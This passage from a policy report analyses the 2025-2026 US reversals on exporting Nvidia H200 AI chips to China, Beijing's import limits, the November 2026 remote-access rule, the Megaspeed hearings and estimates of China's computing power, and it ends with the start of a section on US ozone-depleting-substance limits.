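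### The administration's reasons and the first objections

Trump said the H200 sales would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that officials saw the H200 as a compromise because they did not want to give China Blackwell chips but thought that selling it no American chips would help Huawei.

Some outside analysts agreed. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the ban had achieved exactly what China wanted. It also rejected the charge that the sale would squander America's main advantage in AI, because China would get good American chips but not the best ones.

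McGuire disagreed about Huawei. He calculated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that under the companies' published plans they would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. The two chips Huawei planned for 2026 had a lower TPP than the 910C. He concluded that Huawei's weakness showed that the controls were working.

The disagreement depends on whether an imported H200 replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. The Institute for Progress argued that it would add to the supply, because Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and Beijing could reserve part of the market for domestic chips anyway. That argument is stronger as long as Huawei's production stays low. If production grew enough to meet demand, American sales would take customers from Huawei, and the administration's case would improve.

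Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave a different reason in January, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Earlier presidents had raised the speed limit for exported computers on the same principle, but the Biden administration had rejected it for AI chips. But the H200 was old only by American standards, since no Chinese company expected to match it for almost two years. In the 1990s, by contrast, presidents could usually argue that buyers would soon be able to buy the newly permitted computers elsewhere.

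Members of both parties in Congress objected to the announcement. Several Democratic senators called it a "colossal economic and national security failure" that would help China's industry and military. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said China would use the chips for its military and for surveillance. He also warned Nvidia that China would copy its technology, mass-produce it and try to put the company out of business.

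Moolenaar's military objection was more serious than his objection about copying. Chinese engineers could already study smuggled H200s, and Huawei's main difficulty was manufacturing advanced chips in large numbers, which studying a finished H200 would do little to solve. But the conditions against military use depended on buyers in China telling the truth about their customers.

Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under President Barack Obama, said the decision went against the policy of Democratic and Republican administrations not to assist China's military modernisation. Past policy on computer exports was less consistent, since both Clinton and George W. Bush had raised the speed limit on computers for civilian buyers in China. Some members of Congress sought legislation to limit what a president could approve.

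The Chinese government was a more immediate obstacle to sales than Congress. Around the time BIS published the rule, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for universities and research institutes. Covington warned that if this continued, Chinese regulators might block many of the exports that BIS was willing to license.

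## Few deliveries and new restrictions, February to December 2026

Nvidia delivered hardly any H200s to China in the first half of 2026, although the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers. Licensed sales then reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but Beijing kept many of the chips out of the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. That same week BIS restricted the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies outside China and began requiring licences for chips going to five more countries. BIS left the January policy on the H200 in place.

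### Six months with few deliveries

On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that none had gone to China. In May Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat who wanted "clearer answers", asked Lutnick how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had left the country, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026).

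Some of the delay came from Washington. Nvidia had orders from China, but BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and its turnaround times had risen to 76 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff*. BIS also had to negotiate chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the UAE one by one, because they depended on matching investments in the United States.

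The bureau's leaders slowed licensing further. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and Kessler's predecessors had rarely intervened in individual applications. Lutnick often demanded the final say and had delayed some chip licences.

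If processing took 76 days, an application filed when the January rule took effect would have received an answer around 1 April. Slow processing can therefore explain why Nvidia had sold nothing by February, but it is a weaker explanation for the summer.

By July the department had approved around ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Kessler was answering critics of the H200 policy, but low deliveries were poor evidence that US licensing was strict, because the department had already approved most of the large Chinese buyers and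 the remaining obstacle was the Chinese government.

### China's limits on imports

Beijing began to let some H200s in during the summer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had taken the first deliveries, and that each had a US licence for up to 100,000 chips. If all ten approved companies had the same allowance, the total would have been a million, about what the January cap was thought to permit.

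Most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which could not supply enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse has already cleared US controls, and only Chinese restrictions keep it from being moved to a data centre in Shanghai.

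By early November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, a tenth of the reported maximum.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, that many H200s would have cost $12 billion. Nvidia reported licensed sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter, or about 120,000 chips at that price, and Kessler's testimony suggests that it sold few before then. Nvidia may not have counted all the stored chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high. The sales figure is more reliable, since Nvidia reported it to investors.

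Even $2.4 billion was 40 times what Nvidia had earned from the H20 under licence, and about half of its H20 sales in early 2025, before the government restricted the chip. If the 25% tariff applied to the full amount, the US government collected about $600 million. The actual amount was probably lower, because the tariff applies to a chip's import value.

Beijing had more reason to want the H200 than the H20, because Chinese chipmakers could not match the H200 and Chinese companies were short of computing power. It admitted more H200s than H20s, but far fewer than Washington was willing to license. By licensing imports case by case, Chinese officials could give the largest AI developers some of what they needed while keeping most of the market for domestic chips. Beijing could also admit the stored chips later without asking Washington for anything.

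### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive the week before, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia's sales forecast included no such shipments. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, and Nvidia does not appear to have resumed shipments by 5 December.

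Beijing's import limits are the most likely reason for Nvidia's pause, since customers with thousands of chips stuck in Hong Kong had little use for more. But those limits were months old by then. Nvidia also faced congressional investigations into its sales to Asia, which gave it a political reason to pause. The Commerce Department had not announced that it was withdrawing the licences, so Nvidia could still have shipped under the published rules.

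### The November rule on rented computing power

BIS released its interim final rule on 16 November and put it into effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, in line with a recent executive order.

The new restrictions mainly targeted an old gap in the controls. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS asked for comments on this gap in October 2023 but left it open for three more years.

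An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,840:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, or about 330 of the faster B200s, which is small for training. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training job, 760 H200s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

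The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" data centres that share work and data as a single system. For example, an operator that rents 500 H200s to Chinese companies at each of two sites provides 7.9 million TPP per site, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator's supplier needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

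That advice also suggests a way around the rule. A Chinese company might rent 700 H200s from each of 20 unconnected operators, for a total of 14,000. It could run a separate copy of a finished model at each site, but it could not easily train one large model across all of them, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly. The rule will probably limit training more than everyday use, much like the limits of October 2023.

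The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. An operator that bought its chips for European customers must get a licence before it starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable. Operators can fairly say they relied on BIS's own published opinions.

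BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user, because it did not think they posed the same threat. The chips must be used for nothing else, and the exemption comes with reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). ByteDance could rent thousands of H200s to run TikTok's video feed, for example, but could not also train a chatbot on them. An operator may have difficulty telling which job the chips are doing, because they can do both.

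Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, and it is milder than the policy on owning chips. A supplier still faces a presumption of denial if a Chinese company wants its own H200s in Malaysia, but BIS will consider the application on its merits if the company rents the same chips from a Malaysian operator. This has some logic, because an operator can cut off a tenant, whereas a company that owns its chips keeps them when US policy changes.

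### Licences for five more countries

BIS also began to require a licence for advanced AI chips going to data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centres' customers are. It said these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

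Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, noted that the exemption depends on monthly reports. It does not cover the separate control on remote access, as these examples show:

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American company imports 5,000 H200s for its data centre in Malaysia and has no Chinese customers | No, with monthly reports |
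| A Malaysian company does the same | Yes |
| A German company's data centre in Germany gives a Chinese company access to 700 H200s | No |
| The German data centre gives the Chinese company access to 800 H200s | Yes |
| An American company's data centre in Brazil gives a Chinese company access to 800 H200s | Yes |

The new rule is narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, which it formally repealed. BIS picked out five countries where it saw a particular risk and set no national cap for any of them. However, the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which must wait for a licence to buy the same chips. The five governments may also have the same complaint that Poland and others made in 2025, that Washington was treating them as less trustworthy than their neighbours.

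Singapore's government responded on 16 November that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using a connection with Singapore to break other countries' laws. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reported that the government was reviewing the details with American officials. Singapore had reason to be careful, since BIS had threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerated evasion. China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures.

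Another part of the rule deals with chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which since January 2025 have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer or its parent company is in a country that needs a licence. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, a senator had told Kessler that the unenforced Diffusion Rule had left a loophole in these checks. The senator cited a press report that the loophole might be letting an unknown number of advanced chips reach Beijing.

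BIS also kept one restriction suspended that month. In September 2025 it had extended its blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted ones, but it suspended that rule for a year less than two weeks after Trump met Xi in Busan. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Blacklisted Chinese companies could therefore still buy through subsidiaries in many cases, although a separate rule on foreign subsidiaries applies to AI chips.

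### A dispute over who controls chip policy

When BIS announced the November rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and then asks those bodies and the State Department for comments, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

Chris McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst who had opposed the H200 sales, called this unprecedented. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had similarly complained the week before that his department and others had pressed for action on chip exports for months while Commerce obstructed it.

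However, Commerce seems to have been involved in preparing the rule before BIS released it. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that the administration was preparing such a rule and might show it to companies in September. On 12 November The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described Commerce as close to finishing it. The department may have objected to the rule's contents or timing rather than to the idea. But if it had agreed with the rule, it would have had little reason to announce that someone else had written it.

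Kessler had earlier defended a lighter approach. When a Republican congressman asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global. The department preferred to pursue smugglers under the existing rules, and Peters had told Congress in February that it was increasing those efforts. This position is coherent, since a new rule achieves little without enforcement. But enforcement could not have stopped chip rentals abroad, because BIS's interpretation of the rules had made them legal.

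Commerce also worked harder to approve H200s than to restrict rentals. Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). This is compatible with the reports of a bottleneck, because officials who insist on seeing every licence can delay most of them and hurry a few. Under case-by-case review, two officials could speed up or slow the flow of H200s without any change to the published conditions.

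Some officials had changed position since 2025. That year Bessent had defended the H20 licences and the 15% payment, while Lutnick had opposed selling Blackwell chips to China. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, was more consistent. He had also opposed the Blackwell sales, and the council he ran helped to write the new rule. American policy in November 2026 reflected which of these officials had the president's support, and it could be reversed if that support shifted.

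### Megaspeed and the December hearings

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and rented the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. US officials also suspected it of sending chips to China. The rentals were generally legal before the November rule, but sending the chips to China without a licence would have been a crime.

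Megaspeed became a political problem for Nvidia in November because of an affair between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The two are not related. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice-President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The White House was supporting him in the same month that it imposed a rule he had reason to dislike, since he had lobbied Trump to keep export controls loose.

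The important question for chip policy was what the government had told Nvidia about Megaspeed. Nvidia said that BIS had never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent an "is informed" letter about it, and that Nvidia had blocked further sales in June 2025. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Commerce investigators had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records the month before. Nvidia therefore knew the government was interested but had no formal order to stop selling.

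The AI Diffusion Rule would have made little difference to Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, because companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, only weeks before Nvidia stopped those sales. A letter to Nvidia in 2024 could have stopped far more of them, if officials already had suspicions by then.

Huang told House investigators on 1 December that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export controls and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang acknowledged during 11 hours of questioning that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. According to the Republican majority, Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers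 are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

Nvidia's defence moved the pressure to the Commerce Department. Meeks asked why the administration had not warned the company, vetted the H200 applications carefully or written new rules against smuggling. At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said the door to chips going to China "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

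Scott had already ordered Lutnick to preserve the department's records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. He also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS had sent since 1 January 2025. The list would show Congress how often the bureau had tightened controls on particular companies without publishing a rule. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not agree to testify on 17 December.

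## What the reversals did to China's supply of computing power

The US reversals changed China's supply of computing power less than most forecasts suggested. Legally imported American chips made up about a sixth of the supply by the end of 2025, and H200 deliveries in 2026 added a few per cent at most. Chinese companies got the rest from domestic chipmakers, smugglers and foreign data centres. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 probably had the largest effect of the licensing changes, mainly on China's ability to run AI models.

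### China's computing power by source

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as 1, an H20 as about 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5. The measure ignores memory and software, so it undervalues the H20 and probably overvalues Chinese chips.

The most detailed public count of China's AI chips is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

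| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers publish accounts. Nearly half of it comes from 1.5 million H20s. The figure for Chinese companies' chips includes many that Huawei built with processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so it overstates what China could make alone.

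ChinaTalk estimated smuggling and rentals by running 200,000 simulations, each of which drew every unknown quantity at random from a plausible range. The results depend heavily on those ranges. The estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Supermicro. Rentals are even harder to count, and none of the four big American cloud companies would say how much of its computing power served Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely.

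A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing power China needed to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts worked independently, but both relied on a lot of guesswork, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

Chinese official figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reported a national total of 788 exaflops (788 quintillion operations per second) at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. Official figures for capacity in China would leave out chips rented abroad and probably most smuggled ones.

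By October 2026, the think tank IFP expected China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, with 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled. If trends continued, the total would reach 8.8 million a year later, and the rented share would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, according to 정 (2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, a South Korean news report. IFP made this forecast before the November rule on remote access. If that rule works, it could cut China's future supply by more than the H200 licences have added so far.

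### The H20 restriction and smuggling

Nvidia said the April 2025 restriction cost it about $10.5 billion in H20 sales over two quarters. At $11,500 a chip, the price that the Institute for Progress (IFP) used, that would be about 910,000 chips:

910,000 × 0.15 ≈ 137,000 H100-equivalents

This is only about 5% of ChinaTalk's total. In memory bandwidth, however, the missing chips were equal to about 1.1 million H100s.

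Smuggling made up for some of the loss. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converted this to about 24,000 chips, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s because many were faster B200s. The reported smuggling replaced about a third of the lost processing speed but very little of the lost memory bandwidth.

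Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods. One adjusted public allegations of diverted chips, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The main uncertainty was how much smuggling goes undetected.

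Smuggling grew in 2025, but the H20 restriction can explain only part of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their combined computing power tripled. Much of the increase in computing power therefore came from faster chips, which Chinese buyers would have wanted even without the restriction.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At the power use of typical servers, that would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H200s, or 2.1 million if they were all B200s. Both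 figures are well above Epoch AI's central estimate, although they cover almost a year more. The trade data are weaker evidence for the exact amount, because they include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

### Forecasts for the H200 and actual deliveries

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated how much of the computing power made in 2026 would go to the United States and how much to China. With no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much as China, measured at 8-bit precision. Unlimited H200 sales to China would cut this to between 1.3 and 4 times. If developers learned to use the 4-bit speed of Blackwell chips, the American lead would be 49 times without exports or smuggling, and between 2.1 and 6.7 times with unlimited H200 sales.

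The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the sales, because IFP included smuggled Blackwell chips only in the scenarios with H200 exports. IFP also assumed that Beijing would subsidise purchases by up to $15 billion and that H200 production could take capacity from Blackwell chips.

McGuire assumed sales of three million H200s in 2026, which would have given China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, used the cap in the January 2026 rule to estimate that Nvidia and AMD could sell about 890,000 chips.

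Sales were far lower than forecast, at roughly 120,000 H200s in the quarter to 25 October. The table shows sales and forecasts, along with the reported stock of about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, a figure that may be too high.

| Forecast or limit | Number of chips | Share reached by 120,000 | Share reached by 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire's assumption for 2026 | 3 million | 4% | 20% |
| IAPS's estimate of the cap | 890,000 | 13% | 67% |

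The 120,000 chips would add less than 3% to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP expected China to have by the end of 2026. The stock in Hong Kong would add about 13% if Beijing let all of it in.

Large H200 sales never happened, so these results do not disprove the warnings about them. They do count against the assumption that China would take as many chips as it could get. Chinese companies wanted H200s, and Kozlowskyj (2026), in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, reported orders for more than two million by February. But Beijing stopped most of the purchases. McGuire had thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 to get better chips, but when Washington offered the much better H200, Beijing restricted that too.

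Later forecasts have also had to include rentals and smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. It estimated that withdrawing the H200 licences and enforcing strict controls on smuggling and remote access would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew quickly. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies, the lead would be 3 to 5 times in 2030. Because each scenario combines several measures, the figures don't isolate the effect of the H200 licences.

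### The case for selling

Supporters of chip sales argue that the revenue pays for American research, that Chinese developers will keep using American software, and that a closed market protects Huawei.

TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) estimated Chinese demand for the H200 at $40 billion to $50 billion if supply were unlimited. However, H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia also had little need of Chinese customers while it could sell everything it made elsewhere. IFP reported that manufacturing capacity was so short in 2026 that some customers offered to pay double the usual price, so a new H200 for China would mostly replace a sale to someone else. Chinese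 orders could still raise Nvidia's income by pushing up the prices its other customers pay.

Officials hoped that sales would keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. According to press reports summarised in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, officials considered options ranging from banning all AI chip exports to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei.

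Chinese developers still depend on American hardware. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). But that estimate included smuggled and rented chips, so developers can stay on CUDA without licensed sales. Dependence has given Washington little influence over Beijing. IFP noted that Chinese officials made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips even though the company already had Nvidia chips, and that this caused a training run to fail.

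Chinese companies can also use American hardware to compete with American AI developers. Bresnick (2026) argued in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread around the world. A policy that helps Nvidia may therefore hurt other American companies.

More evidence supports the argument about Huawei. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market to grow in. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to Huawei's success in mobile networks. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).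 Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000.

Nvidia's figure must include many chips other than the H20 and H200, since it sold very few of either in that period. The numbers are therefore better evidence of market share than of computing power. US controls reduced Nvidia's supply, but Beijing was also protecting Huawei by limiting imports that Washington had approved.

Protection also cannot give Huawei the parts it lacks. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main limit was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. A larger market gives Huawei more money and more experience with customers, but in 2026 Huawei could not turn much of the extra demand into chips.

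Huawei has still advanced faster than McGuire and IFP expected. ServerNews reported that it now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. The chip belongs to the generation that was due to match the H200 in late 2027. McGuire's forecast of Huawei's total output looks more accurate. He expected it to make between one and two million chips in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate is in the middle of that range.

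### The case against selling

Opponents of chip sales argue that the sales would help China where it is weakest, because its AI developers lack computing power most. McGuire noted that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, and that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers and electricity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with Chinese developers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells the chips.

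Events after the November rule support the claim about scarcity. 정 reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu was struggling with a model it had planned to release that month. Moonshot, another developer, expected the time between its main releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost access to foreign computing power. These reports came within weeks of the rule, and companies may exaggerate the harm to influence policy, but they suggest that Chinese chips could not quickly replace rented foreign ones.

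Chinese companies are also short of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* pointed out that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some Chinese start-ups could not have afforded many H200s even without export controls.

Opponents have weaker evidence that more computing power produces a proportionate lead in AI. IFP estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models were only about 6.5 months behind. IFP attributed this partly to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese companies can copy much of the progress this way, withholding chips will slow them less than the difference in hardware suggests. The lag may grow as controls tighten. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under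 threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that it could reach nine months, and also mentioned a crackdown on distillation.

How much a lead of several months matters depends partly on how much AI can speed up its own development, which Rhodium Group called the central disagreement. If AI systems can soon build their successors without human help, the country with more computing power may gain a lead that others cannot close, and even modest H200 sales could hurt the United States. If AI research speeds up gradually, China will have time to catch up, and keeping its developers dependent on American chips may be more useful than withholding them.

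### The cost of unpredictability

The reversals could have affected China's supply by changing how many chips it could buy and by making buyers doubt that the rules would last. The forecasts by IFP, McGuire and Rhodium compare looser limits with tighter ones. None isolates the effect of changing the rules repeatedly, so the evidence on unpredictability comes mostly from individual cases.

Stockpiling had the most measurable effect on China's supply. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei could make 430,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026 from foreign memory that it had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in during 2025. Each chip has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so together they would provide more than a third of Huawei's computing power for the year. But Huawei would have had even more reason to stockpile before a permanent ban. It could stockpile because it had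 months of warning before the December 2024 rule, and a government can also give too much warning of a stable policy.

The sudden H20 restriction prevented stockpiling but left Nvidia with a large charge for unsold chips. A transition period would have reduced the charge by letting more of the chips reach China. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its 2027 financial year. EconoTimes linked this to Chinese restrictions, which prevented Nvidia from selling all the chips its US licences covered. The H200 charge is therefore weak evidence of the cost of American unpredictability.

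Chinese commentators raised the risk of another reversal. The Emerging Technology Observatory found an argument in China's debate over the H200 that erratic US policy had created a problem of trust, and that companies would still worry about losing their supply. But companies ordered two million H200s, which shows that many were willing to take the risk. The doubts probably mattered more to the Chinese government, although it might have restricted imports even if US policy had been steadier.

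Companies in other countries also lost money when the rules changed. 정 reported that Damac, an Emirati developer that had supplied Nvidia computing power to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the November rule took effect. Nanos and colleagues cited reports that banks had paused loans for related projects and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A rule expected for years would also have ended these projects, but fewer companies would have started them.

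There is less evidence about allied governments. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, warned that Washington had sent "mixed signals" in January by opening the way for H200 sales while Congress considered limits on remote access. Allies that restrict their own companies' sales to China have reason to worry, since those companies could lose business to American firms if Washington loosens its own controls. But the memo does not show that any ally weakened its controls for that reason.

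## US limits on ozone-depleting substances under seven presidents, 1987 to 2026

The United States has never pushed back its phase-out dates for CFCs or HCFCs, or the steps of its HFC phase-down. But Congress delayed the ban on methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, and growers used it under exemptions for another 12 years after the ban took effect. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also relaxed rules on equipment containing HFCs in both of Donald Trump's terms.

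### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, but American companies kept using them in other products. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and formal talks on a treaty to limit CFCs began in December 1986. The State Department and EPA initially called for a 95% cut.

Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition within the administration, with support from officials in the Commerce and Agriculture departments and the White House budget office. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that he had proposed a campaign encouraging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as a possible alternative to limiting CFCs. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, asked in early 1987 whether the administration had ever decided that the science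 justified a phase-down.

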